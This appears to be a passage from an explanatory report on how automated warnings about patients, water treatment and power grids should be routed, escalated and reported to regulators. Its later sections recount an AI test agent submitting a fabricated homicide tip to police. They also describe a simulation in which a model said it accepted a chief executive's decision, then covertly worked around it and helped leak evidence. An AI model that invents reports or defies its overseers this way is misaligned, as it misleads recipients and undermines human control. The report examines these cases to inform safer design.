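The simplest arrangement is to alert the staff already caring for the patient. Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, which uses fixed rules to give points for abnormal vital signs. Deaths and intensive-care admissions did not change. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and front-line nurses largely ignored the score, as Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) recount in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*.

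Other bedside systems have done better. CONCERN, the predictive model that draws on nurses' record-keeping, showed its score to the care team. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 per cent of patients in the trial died with the score and 0.95 per cent without it, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where a predictive model's alert came with a joint procedure for nurses and doctors. The share of patients who needed a response team, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert.

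Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, sends software alerts about ward patients to a remote team rather than directly to ward staff. Its Advance Alert Monitor, a statistical model, estimates every hour how likely a patient is to die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It sends an alert when that risk reaches 8 per cent. At that threshold, it produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and detects 49 per cent of deteriorations.

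These alerts go to a specially trained nurse working remotely, and ward staff do not see them. The remote nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the doctor. The remote nurse then checks that staff follow the procedure. The rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients.

Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to this response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same score at a hospital that did not yet have the program. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16 per cent lower with the program (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 22 per cent). The absolute difference was 3.8 percentage points. If the program caused all of that difference, it prevented about one death for every 26 patients with an alert.

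The 19 hospitals in the analysis adopted the program at different times, which helps to separate its effect from a general improvement in care. However, practical considerations largely determined the order, and six hospitals accounted for about three-quarters of the stays with the program. The researchers found no consistent change in monitoring or treatment that could explain the lower mortality, and they acknowledge that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could have caused it.

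Remote screening suits slow dangers best. Kaiser's 12-hour warnings give a nurse time to read the patient's record, but a chlorine leak would not. A remote team also adds a step that can fail. Scottish Water's control centre screens alarms for its works, and its staff took nearly nine hours to send anyone to Turret. At Kaiser, the remote nurse contacts the hospital and then follows up, a safeguard that Turret lacked.

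The third arrangement sends the alert straight to a rapid-response team. Nahass and colleagues studied this arrangement at 11 hospitals in New Jersey (*NEJM AI*, July 2026). The hospitals used Epic's Deterioration Index, a predictive model that draws on 31 items from the patient's record. As Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the software recalculates a score every 15 minutes and notifies the team's phones when the score passes 60. The software sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a response-team call or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospital group chose to alert the response team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor.

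RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1 per cent before the rollout to 18.6 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18 per cent lower. Response teams were activated in 37.5 per cent of high-risk stays, up from 25.3 per cent, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

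Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rightly calls the result an association, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" the alerts' effect. The hospitals also trained their staff and added alerts to the electronic record, and the researchers credit the combination. Anything else that changed between the two periods could also have contributed. For instance, if the rollout led nurses to record vital signs more often, more mildly ill patients might have passed a score of 60, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

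The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18 per cent fall in the odds would reduce a death rate of 23.1 per cent to about 19.8 per cent, a drop of 3.3 percentage points. Activations rose by 12.2 points, so more than one in four of the additional activations would have had to save a life to explain the whole effect. More likely, some patients benefited from earlier activations or other parts of the program, and some of the difference had nothing to do with the alerts.

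Kollef and colleagues also sent automated alerts to a response team in an older randomised trial. Escobar and colleagues report that the trial found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths or intensive-care admissions. It was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

| Study | First recipient | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedoya and colleagues | Ward staff | Not randomised | No change in deaths |
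| CONCERN | Care team | Randomised by unit | Deaths 0.55% against 0.95% |
| The 2024 study of joint alerts | Nurse and doctor | Not randomised | 10.4 points fewer emergencies |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurse | Staggered rollout | 16% lower risk of death |
| Kollef and colleagues | Response team | Randomised | Shorter stays, no change in deaths |
| Nahass and colleagues | Response team | Before and after | 18% lower odds of death |

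The studies define success differently. Nahass and colleagues treat more response-team activations as a sign that the system worked, while the 2024 study counts each one as a bad outcome. An activation can mean that staff acted early or that they let the patient get too ill, so hospitals should judge an alert mainly by deaths and other lasting harm.

No arrangement is clearly best, and staffing may matter more than the recipient's title. Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which a single small hospital cannot do. A response team is a good first recipient only if its members are free to respond. At Duke University Hospital, software that predicts patient deterioration notifies the response team's charge nurse directly. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports 8.7 notifications a day, which one person can probably manage.

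### What nurses report

Nurses handle the alerts under all three arrangements, and their accounts describe problems that mortality figures do not show. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, begins with "Susan", a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real ones. While she checks on one patient, a "virtual nurse" whose name and location she never learns sends her an alert about another patient at risk of falling. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

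The AI Now Institute is openly critical of the AI industry. Wells and Park call AI "a marketing term" and describe its spread through hospitals as haphazard and seemingly covert. Susan is a composite character based on focus groups with nurses, so her story can illustrate a problem but not show how common it is. Still, her interruption points to a design fault, because she cannot ask the sender why the second patient is more urgent or reply that she is busy with the first. Including a name and a call-back number in every warning would be a cheap remedy.

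Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse on the response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians' decisions and that it tests and monitors the tools continuously.

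If Mitchell means the Advance Alert Monitor, half would be a low share of false alarms for a system that warns when a patient's risk reaches 8 per cent. Escobar and colleagues checked whether the extra attention to patients with alerts harmed other patients, and found that mortality among ward patients without an alert was no higher under the program. This only partly addresses Mitchell's concern, because many of the high-risk patients he worries about would have had alerts themselves.

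Bedside alerts can also contain too little information for nurses. UC Davis Health, in California, tried a chest sensor called BioButton that notified nurses of changes in vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found the messages too vague to act on, and said that nurses detected trouble in the sickest patients before the device did. The hospital stopped using it after about a year because it had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

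Euronews (2025) reports that one nurses' union in the United States wants its members protected from discipline if they disregard automated advice. Hart's case shows why this matters when choosing who should receive an alert. If staff have to follow an alert regardless of what they see, they cannot use their knowledge to correct its mistakes.

### Building the escalation path

An escalation path takes over when the first recipient does not deal with the warning. A complete one has six steps:

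1. The software sends the warning, and the recipient's device returns a delivery receipt.
2. The recipient acknowledges the warning, which records their name and the time.
3. A timer runs, with a limit that depends on the time to harm.
4. If the limit passes, the software alerts the next person and keeps alerting the first.
5. The second attempt uses a different channel, such as a phone call after a text message.
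6. The warning closes only when the condition has ended or somebody records a reason for leaving it.

A missing delivery receipt could have shown within minutes that the Phantasialand email had not arrived. But a receipt shows only that a device has the message, and even an acknowledgement may not make action more likely. In a study of abnormal scans that radiologists had flagged to other doctors, doctors did not follow up in time on 7.3 per cent of the acknowledged alerts and 9.7 per cent of the unacknowledged ones, a difference that could be due to chance. At Ringford, the acknowledgement hid an alarm that was still active.

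Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, tested a path with three steps. Fixed rules searched the records of about 118,400 patients for possible signs of cancer that had received no follow-up. They flagged 1,256 patients, and human reviewers confirmed that 749 needed attention. For 369 of these patients, the researchers contacted the doctor or other clinician responsible:

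| Step | Cases | Follow-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secure email | 369 | 41 (11%) |
| Up to three phone calls, a week later | 328 | 225 (69%) |
| Message to the clinic director | 11 | 5 (45%) |

Being a second reminder gave the phone calls an advantage, but they were made in cases where email had already failed. The large gap is therefore good evidence for changing the channel rather than resending the same message. Calls to nurses worked as well as calls to the clinicians themselves.

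The escalation path also had a gap, because the researchers informed the clinic director only when nobody could take their call. In 92 cases, a quarter of the patients, they reached somebody by phone but still found no follow-up, and they escalated no further.

Radiologists face the same choice of channel. *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026) recommends a conversation for the most urgent findings, at least to confirm that someone has seen the report, and software for less urgent ones. In a poll of 96 delegates at a European radiology congress that year, 45 per cent had no formal policy for alerting the doctor who requested the scan. The two channels should not depend on the same equipment, because an email and a chat message from one provider can fail together.

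Meyer and colleagues counted a documented decision to wait as follow-up. This is sensible because a doctor who records why a slightly raised test result can wait has dealt with the warning. But "pump starting up" may explain a few minutes of cloudy water, not eight hours, so the software should reopen the warning if the reading stays high for longer than the recorded reason can explain.

Staff should also close a warning as part of responding to it. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined allegations that at least 12 clinicians each had 5,000 to 10,000 unaddressed alerts (VA OIG, 2021). Clinicians there could act on a test result in the patient's record without clearing the alert, so a long list did not show which patients were still waiting. A warning without a timer can be forgotten for years, as a test reading was at North Hyde, an electricity substation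 in London.

### An example with 60 minutes to harm

Suppose that chlorine dosing stops at a waterworks, and that undisinfected water will reach the first homes 60 minutes later. The software needs 5 minutes to detect the fault. Whoever takes charge needs 10 minutes to understand the problem and decide, and shutting off the supply takes 15. The utility keeps 5 minutes in reserve. The rest is available for finding somebody to take charge, and n recipients have to share it:

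time per recipient = (60 − 5 − 10 − 15 − 5) / n = 25 / n

One person can have 25 minutes, two can have 12.5 minutes each, and five can have only 5. With three recipients and 8 minutes each, the path looks like this:

| Minute | Step |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Dosing stops |
| 5 | The software alerts the duty operator |
| 13 | With no response, it phones the shift supervisor and keeps alerting the operator |
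| 21 | With still no response, it phones the on-call manager as well |
| 29 | Latest time for somebody to take charge |
| 39 | Latest time for a decision |
| 54 | The supply is shut off |
| 60 | Undisinfected water would have reached the first homes |

If nobody has taken charge by minute 29, the controls should shut off the supply automatically, as Leixlip's now do when an operator doesn't answer an alarm. If harm would come after 30 minutes instead of 60, the formula gives a negative number, meaning there would be no time to wait for even one person and the shutdown would have to be automatic from the start.

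The escalation path needs a second timer for a recipient who acknowledges the warning and then does nothing. Suppose the operator acknowledges it at minute 13, just in time, and has 10 minutes to record a decision. If none appears by minute 23, the software phones the supervisor, who has 8 minutes to take charge, 10 to decide and 15 to shut off the supply. The shutdown is then complete by minute 56, which is still soon enough and uses only one minute of the reserve. If the acknowledgement had ended the escalation, nobody else would have heard about the fault before the water reached the homes.

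### One person at a time or everyone at once?

Alerting all three people at minute 5 would seem safer. As a rough model, suppose that each person takes 10 minutes on average to respond, is equally likely to respond in any minute, and acts independently of the others. The chance that somebody takes charge by minute 29 is then:

| Arrangement | Chance of a response |
|---|---:|
| Operator only | 91% |
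| Three people in turn, each alert stopping when the next begins | 91% |
| Three people in turn, with earlier alerts continuing | 99.2% |
| All three at once | 99.9% |
| All three at once, each taking twice as long on average | 97.3% |

In this model, passing the warning along gains nothing if the software cancels each person's alert when it moves to the next. Keeping the earlier alerts active removes most of the risk. Alerting everyone at once reduces the risk slightly more, but it interrupts three people every time, while alerting them in sequence interrupts about 1.5 on average. In a system with many false alarms, that difference soon adds to alert fatigue.

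The last row allows for diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because they assume somebody else will act. If sharing the alert makes each person respond 50 per cent more slowly on average, alerting everyone at once loses its advantage over alerting them one at a time.

The study of flagged scans suggests that this effect can be serious. Of the 92 alerts without timely follow-up, 53 had gone to at least two doctors, according to AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows*. The odds of missing follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients as with one, perhaps because each doctor thought the other was responsible. The researchers did not assign the number of recipients at random, and radiologists may have alerted two doctors when it was unclear who was in charge of the patient, but in those 53 cases alerting more than one doctor still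 did not lead to timely follow-up.

If there is time, the software should by default alert people one after another. If there isn't, it should alert everyone at once, name one person who is in charge, and tell the others to step in if that person has not responded by a stated time.

### Going around the usual recipient

The clearest case for skipping the first person on the list is a danger that will cause harm before that person could respond. Another is a warning about the recipient's own actions. If somebody at a waterworks disables a turbidity alarm, as happened at O'Brien's Bridge, a message to the staff on site may go to the person who disabled it, so it should also go to a manager elsewhere. A warning should also go to the next person when the recipient keeps dismissing it while the readings get worse.

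*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues more broadly for automatic notification. Hospitals with response teams still fail to rescue some patients, mostly because of problems with monitoring or with calling the team, both of which depend on individual bedside staff. Industries with high safety standards use redundancy so that the failure of one person or part does not bring down the whole system. Software that notifies the response team directly provides this redundancy. It should still tell the bedside nurse, who can reach the patient first and may know why the alert is wrong.

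People need a second route too, because they may notice a danger that the software has missed or that the usual recipient has dismissed. English hospitals provide one under Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff call a helpline for an urgent review. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who developed sepsis and died at 13 after serious failings in her care. The scheme began at 143 pilot sites in 2024, and BBC News' *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* reported its extension in September 2025.

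The helplines received 12,301 calls in the first 18 months, according to NHS England (2026). Of these, 4,047 (about a third) helped to identify acute deterioration, 2,310 led to a change in treatment, and 524 led to a transfer to a higher level of care that the health service classes as potentially life-saving. By comparison, 12 per cent of patients flagged by the first Epic Sepsis Model had sepsis. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that worried people are a useful source of warnings. It is unclear how many patients would have died without a call, since staff might have noticed some of the same problems soon afterwards.

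Staff made more than 1,500 of the Martha's Rule calls, according to The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026). About two in three of those calls identified a deteriorating patient, compared with fewer than one in three calls from patients and families. This means staff recognised a real deterioration more than 1,000 times and still needed a route outside the usual one. Only about one in three people know the scheme exists, so many families who could use it will not think to call.

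Control rooms could use a similar route. In 2003, AEP's phone calls about failing lines went to the same FirstEnergy operators who wrongly believed their silent alarms were working. A caller whose warning has been dismissed should be able to reach someone who has not made up their mind.

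## When should a warning go outside the organisation, and may an AI send it?

An escalation path inside a company ends with its managers. If they decide to wait, the regulator, hospitals and households may learn of a danger days after the company did. This happened in November 2025 at Pembury, a treatment works in south-east England that supplies most of Tunbridge Wells with water.

### Late notice at Pembury

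South East Water, which runs the works, treats groundwater with a coagulant, then passes it through four flotation and filtration units and carbon filters before disinfecting it. The alarms and automatic shutdowns used fixed limits. The Drinking Water Inspectorate reconstructed the failure from site logs, instrument records and staff statements:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November | Turbidity begins to rise at two of the four filtration units |
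| 19 November | All four units begin to deteriorate |
| 22 November, 15:01 | A "very high" turbidity alarm produces work orders, with no sign of specific follow-up |
| 25 November | Water leaving one unit has been above 1 NTU for about 36 hours |
| 26 November, about 17:25 | The works shuts down automatically because the water is too cloudy |
| 27 November, evening | The company, already using tankers to top up a reservoir, escalates internally |
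| 29 November | The company forms an incident team and asks other water companies for help; homes lose supply |
| 30 November, 09:49 | The company notifies the Inspectorate |
| 3 December | The company issues a boil water notice |

Water companies in England must notify the Drinking Water Inspectorate as soon as they become aware of "any actual or likely emergency" affecting supply. In one supply failure, which affected up to 60,170 people, the Inspectorate concluded that the company's use of tankers already pointed to a potential emergency, and that its incident team and request for help were further reasons to report. The company had breached its duty by waiting about two and a half days after escalating the problem internally.

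David Hinton, the company's chief executive, defended the timing to MPs in January 2026 (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Reforming the water sector*, 2026). He said adjusting the coagulant was ordinary work until staff realised on Saturday 29 November that everything they would normally try had failed. The company then told local emergency planners. He said it waits until an impact is "fairly certain" so that it does not keep notifying people and then standing them down.

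This threshold seems far too high, even though false alarms take up a regulator's time. If "fairly certain" means 80 per cent, the cost-loss rule supports waiting only if a needless notice does four times as much harm as a timely one prevents. A needless notice would lead to some phone calls and perhaps a weekend of standby pay. A timely one would have given the council, care homes and clinics at least a working day to prepare. Instead, the company opened its first bottled water station on Saturday in Tonbridge, a different town, partly because Christmas shoppers had filled the car parks it had planned to use. The Inspectorate found that a lack of support led to closures at a kidney treatment centre.

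The company also lacked measurements that could have explained the problem. It did not continuously monitor the coagulant dose or the temperature of the incoming water, which fell from about 12 to 8.5°C in eight days. An aluminium monitor had stopped working and nobody had replaced it. Engineers had specified automatic dosing in 2015, but the company never installed it and could not tell the Inspectorate why. Verity Mitchell reports in *South East Water Pembury failure cost £30m* that the chief inspector, Marcus Rink, said staff were "flying blind". Staff were on site only during the day from Monday to Friday, and nobody could see the coagulation process from a control room.

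Even so, the turbidity readings alone showed the decline. A running total such as CUSUM, applied to the four filtration units, could probably have flagged it a week before the first shutdown. It would not have identified the cause, but a regulator can start asking questions without knowing the cause.

Hinton first said that the chemistry of the incoming water had changed in a way the company had not seen in 20 years. The Inspectorate compared five years of data and found that the water was within its normal range. In April 2026, Hinton told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that there had "definitely" been early warnings and that the company should have reacted to them sooner. Loveday reports in *SEW accepts responsibility for foreseeable Tunbridge outages* that the company also accepted that the failure was foreseeable.

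During the failure, staff lost time on a theory that they had received a bad batch of coagulant, which tests later disproved. People who believe they are about to fix a problem see little reason to report it, even if they aren't trying to hide anything. A duty to report a "likely" emergency is useful because it applies before they have run out of fixes to try.

The boil water notice had the unusual purpose of letting the company run the works with cloudier water than the normal limits allowed, so that people could at least wash and flush toilets. The Inspectorate's review of 217 treated water samples found no evidence of a microbiological risk from the works. The notice ended on 12 December.

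### Duties to tell regulators and the public

Laws differ in what triggers a report, how long an organisation has, and whether anyone else must act if it stays silent.

| Duty | Trigger | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| English water emergencies | An actual or likely emergency | As soon as the company is aware |
| US drinking water, most urgent class | A violation or emergency that could cause serious illness after short exposure | 24 hours to tell the public and consult the state regulator |
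| Lead in US drinking water | Samples above the federal action level | 24 hours to tell the public |
| US Department of Energy grid reports | Listed events, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes | 1 hour for the most serious, 6 hours for others |
| NERC grid reports | Listed events | 24 hours after the company recognises the event, or the end of the next business day if later |

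Under the American drinking-water rule, a significant interruption in a key treatment process can count as an emergency if it could make people ill, even if no test has failed. The grid rules mostly cover events that have already happened, so a utility whose software predicts a blackout this afternoon generally has no duty under them to report the prediction. Separate operating standards do require grid operators to warn one another about threats to the system.

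The lead rule came out of the crisis in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city changed its water source without adding the chemicals that stop pipes from corroding, and lead entered the water. The US EPA's inspector general later found that the agency had the authority and enough information to issue an emergency order in June 2015, but it did not issue one until January 2016. Congress responded that December with a law requiring the EPA to issue the notice itself if neither the utility nor the state has done so within 24 hours of the agency learning of the excess lead.

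Congress set a time limit for a named sender to give the warning and provided for a second sender as a backup. The English duty has no backup sender, and it could not easily have had one at Pembury, because a regulator cannot pass on a warning it has not received. A backup sender needs its own source of information, which is one argument for letting monitoring software report outside the company.

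### Does a prediction make an organisation aware?

Suppose that on 19 November a predictive model had given Pembury a 30 per cent chance of failing within ten days. The company would then have been aware of a likely emergency only if a 30 per cent chance counts as "likely" and a company counts as knowing what its software has calculated.

In everyday speech, "likely" often means more probable than not, so a 30 per cent chance would not qualify, but English courts do not always read the word that way. In a child-protection case in 1995, Lord Nicholls took "likely" to mean a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. That case does not govern water companies, but if a regulator adopted the same reading, a 30 per cent chance of losing supply would count as likely. A much lower chance of contamination might also count, because a larger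 loss lowers the threshold, as in the cost-loss rule.

The Inspectorate used South East Water's conduct to judge what the company knew. A company that orders tankers evidently thinks it may run short of water. By the same logic, a manager who reads a forecast and starts to prepare is aware of the danger. The rules do not clearly settle whether a company is aware of a danger when no one has opened the forecast.

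A regulator could define in advance when a forecast counts as awareness. For instance, a company might count as aware when a calibrated model puts the risk above 20 per cent and no qualified person has recorded a reason to reject the forecast within four hours. Counting every forecast would give companies a reason not to buy predictive software, or to set its warning threshold so high that it rarely warned anyone, while counting none would let them ignore an accurate forecast until the service failed.

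How readily warnings go to the regulator has to depend on how many its staff can handle, as well as on the danger. Rink told MPs that the Inspectorate has fewer than 60 people. If 1,000 treatment works each sent it one false forecast a month, it would receive about 33 false forecasts a day.

### A mistaken warning to a whole province

At about 7:23 am on 12 January 2020, phones, televisions and radios across Ontario carried an emergency alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station near Toronto. There had been no incident, and no fixed limit, statistical model or AI had detected anything. A duty officer at the province's emergency operations centre was testing the alert system at a change of shift and had used the live version instead of the training one.

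The message said that there had been no abnormal release of radioactivity and that people near the station did not need to act. Staff soon recognised the mistake but were unsure how to correct it. The second alert went out at 9:11, 108 minutes after the first. Ontario Power Generation, which runs the station, had already said on social media that there was no danger, but that would not have reached everyone who received the first alert.

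Over two days, people placed about 32,000 orders for potassium iodide tablets, which help to protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine, compared with the usual 100 to 200 a month. People took the alert seriously, which doesn't look like alert fatigue, and some households near the station ended up better prepared than before. The orders don't show whether people will believe the next alert.

The delay caused much of the avoidable harm. An organisation that can alert millions of people should make alerts harder to send than to retract. For example, it could require two people to send an alert but only one to withdraw it, and write the correction in advance. Anyone testing the system, whether a person or an AI agent, should also use equipment that cannot reach the public.

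### The false tip in Philadelphia

An AI test reached the outside world on 18 July 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told a language-model agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the agent wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The agent had seen nobody, and the website gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had forbidden the agent to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

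The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not mislead detectives. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, and that they called the delay "unacceptable".

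Anthropic disclosed the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with several other unintended actions that it judged to have had "minimal real-world impact". In this case the impact was small because of a spam filter, which might also have discarded a true tip.

The agent was not trying to warn anyone of a danger, so the case provides little evidence of how often an agent monitoring a waterworks would report a nonexistent fault. But it shows that a list of forbidden actions can leave out the one that matters. It is safer to give a monitoring agent a short list of permitted recipients and have the surrounding software block all other outside contact, rather than relying on written instructions alone. The case also shows that a developer can take months to notice a false report, so the recipient needs a quick way to ask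 whether a message is genuine.

### What developers tell their models

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to an outside party without permission, once it has exhausted other options. For now, however, it wants Claude to treat such reporting as essentially ruled out, because it believes that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not set up support for unauthorised reports by AI. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has explicitly opened.

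OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, bars models from pursuing goals, such as enforcing laws or morality through whistleblowing, that neither their instructions nor the document gives them. If somebody faces imminent harm, a model should express concern and offer safety information in the conversation, but it must not try to tip off another person unless instructed to.

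Neither policy prevents a utility from connecting an agent to its regulator. If the utility has told the agent to report any loss of chlorine, the agent is following instructions when it does so. The policies matter when managers have refused to report, or when nobody has decided whether the agent may report.

Models do not always behave as their developers intend. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 act as an assistant at a fictional version of the company. Its instructions included doing the right thing "even when it's hard". The model found evidence that a new AI system had failed a safety test and emailed the chief executive. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed.

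The model told him it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, considered this a loss of control even if the motive was ethical. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI company, cautioned that researchers can build such scenarios to produce a particular result. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how often this would happen at a real utility. But it shows that a model can say it respects a refusal and then work around it, so a utility should not rely on such assurances alone.

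The companies' own staff can also contact the authorities. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks. Brinsa criticises the company for publishing no threshold for such reports. Human review can catch some of a model's mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell how likely or serious a danger must be before the company reports it.

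### Should an agent be able to go over its managers' heads?

One argument for letting an AI report directly is that the people who control a warning may have reasons to hold it back. At O'Brien's Bridge, where somebody had disabled the turbidity alarm, the Irish regulator learned of the problems only about six weeks later. An AI agent has no bonus or promotion to protect, and it can send a report at any hour. Direct reporting would also help where managers are honest but mistaken, as they seem to have been at Pembury.

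One reply is that an agent has only some of the relevant information. Tankers may be covering planned maintenance, and a disabled alarm may have a temporary replacement that nobody entered in the log. In the simulation, the model had no access to what else the chief executive had considered. Employees who report their managers also have incomplete information, but they can usually ask someone in person.

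Such errors do more harm at scale, because a flaw that would lead an employee to make one false report can lead a model running at hundreds of sites to make hundreds. O'Reilly's essay *whistle blowing models* warns of false positives "going through the roof" and harming real people. At a waterworks, they could harm operators whom a model wrongly accuses of concealment, or households that stop trusting safe water.

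A direct report is useful only when the danger is real and the organisation would otherwise have reported it late or never, and the rarity of such cases adds to the problem. Suppose 1,000 waterworks have 20 serious emergencies a year, and companies fail to report 5 of them in time. The AI agents, one at each waterworks, detect 80 per cent of these failures, but each agent also makes one false report every five years. The table compares sending the agents' reports straight to the regulator with sending them first to a company safety officer, who normally passes on 90 per cent of the true reports and 5 per cent of the false ones.

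| Reports reaching the regulator each year | True | False | Share that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct from the agent | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| After review by a safety officer | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| After review by an officer who gives in to pressure on half the true reports | 2 | 10 | 17% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate each side's worry. Review removes most of the false reports, but a weak reviewer also removes many of the reports that justified having the system. A 2 per cent share might still be worth a regulator's time if the regulator could check each report with a five-minute phone call, as Cincinnati's staff checked their water alerts.

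The risk of manipulation is harder to address. Someone trying to cause a panic could feed false readings to a sensor or put a misleading sentence in a maintenance note that the agent reads. An alarm triggered by a fixed limit is also vulnerable to false readings, but not to misleading text. An agent with authority to alert the public would be an especially attractive target.

The law does not provide an obvious route either. Whistleblowing laws in Britain and the United States generally protect workers, which software is not. A regulator that receives a message from an AI agent may not know whether the company authorised it, who can answer questions about it, or whether the agent had any right to disclose the data. In a hospital, the evidence would usually include a patient's confidential record. These problems are good reasons to arrange a channel before an emergency, and they would be less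 serious once one existed.

### Channels between silence and direct reporting

The easiest arrangement to introduce is for the agent to report to a named safety officer inside the organisation. The officer should work outside the operations department and have written authority to notify the regulator without the chief executive's consent. The officer can ask the control room about an odd reading and discard obvious mistakes. But the company still pays the officer's salary, and one person cannot cover every night. The agent's reports should therefore also go into a log that the company cannot edit and the regulator can inspect, so that there is a record if the officer suppresses a warning.

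A reporting channel agreed with the regulator provides the missing legal route and fits the exceptions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The agreement would specify which events the software may report, what data it may include, how many reports it may send each month, how the regulator can verify the sender, and whom to phone at the site.

Cars already do something similar. New car models in the European Union must have eCall, which automatically phones the emergency services after a serious crash. A fixed rule triggers the call, usually when an airbag inflates, and the car sends its location and opens a voice line. The operator can then ask the people in the car whether they need help, so a person can check the warning a few seconds after it is sent without delaying it.

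Even when a channel for warnings has been agreed, the people receiving them can stop responding if too many are false. In October 2024, London's fire brigade stopped responding during the day to automatic fire alarms in most commercial buildings unless somebody confirmed a fire, because so many had been false. A water regulator with a few dozen staff would stop responding sooner. At first it should accept only a few kinds of report, preferably ones that are easy to verify.

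Many of these would not need an AI agent, because ordinary software can record the use of tankers, a request for help from another company or a change to a shutdown limit. At Pembury, staff raised the turbidity limit for a ten-minute breach from 0.3 to 0.6 NTU after the first shutdown, and changed it several more times over the next few days. A language model would be more useful for reading the site's log, where staff had noted failed filter washes on 21 and 23 November, and for summarising those failures alongside the turbidity alarms.

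Human confirmation with a time limit combines these arrangements. The software drafts a notice, and the safety officer can send it, correct it, or reject it with a recorded reason. If the officer does nothing before the limit, the notice goes to the regulator marked "unconfirmed". Suppose that South East Water had used this procedure whenever the only works supplying an area had failed to return to normal service within four hours of a shutdown, with two hours for the officer to respond:

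| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 November, 17:25 | The works shuts down |
| 21:25 | The works is still not back in normal service, so the software drafts a notice |
| 23:25 | With no response from the officer, the notice goes to the regulator |
| 30 November, 09:49 | The company's actual notification |

The regulator would have received the warning roughly 82 hours earlier. The trigger looks good partly because it comes from a case whose outcome is known. Before adopting it, a regulator should count how many notices it would have produced at every works over the previous few years, and how many of those shutdowns led to no harm.

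An officer might reject the notice instead, as Hinton's account suggests the company would have done. The regulator should see rejections too, perhaps in a weekly list, and the software should draft a new notice if the situation gets worse. The Inspectorate would have learned a good deal about Pembury by seeing three rejected notices from that one works in four days.

Software should usually not send a warning to the public unless a person has confirmed it. If nobody confirms a draft boil water notice in time, the software should pass it to the duty officer at the regulator or health authority. A false alert to a province can frighten millions of people, which is much worse than wasting a few hours of an official's time. But the software should warn people directly if the danger will hurt them before any official could read the draft. For example, a siren beside a leaking chlorine store should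 sound at once, and it reaches only the people who need to leave.

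## Who is answerable when a warning is ignored, wrong or never sent?

At Pembury, South East Water was several days late in telling its regulator about a danger. At the North Hyde substation in west London, National Grid Electricity Transmission held a warning about one of its transformers for more than six and a half years, and nobody acted on it.

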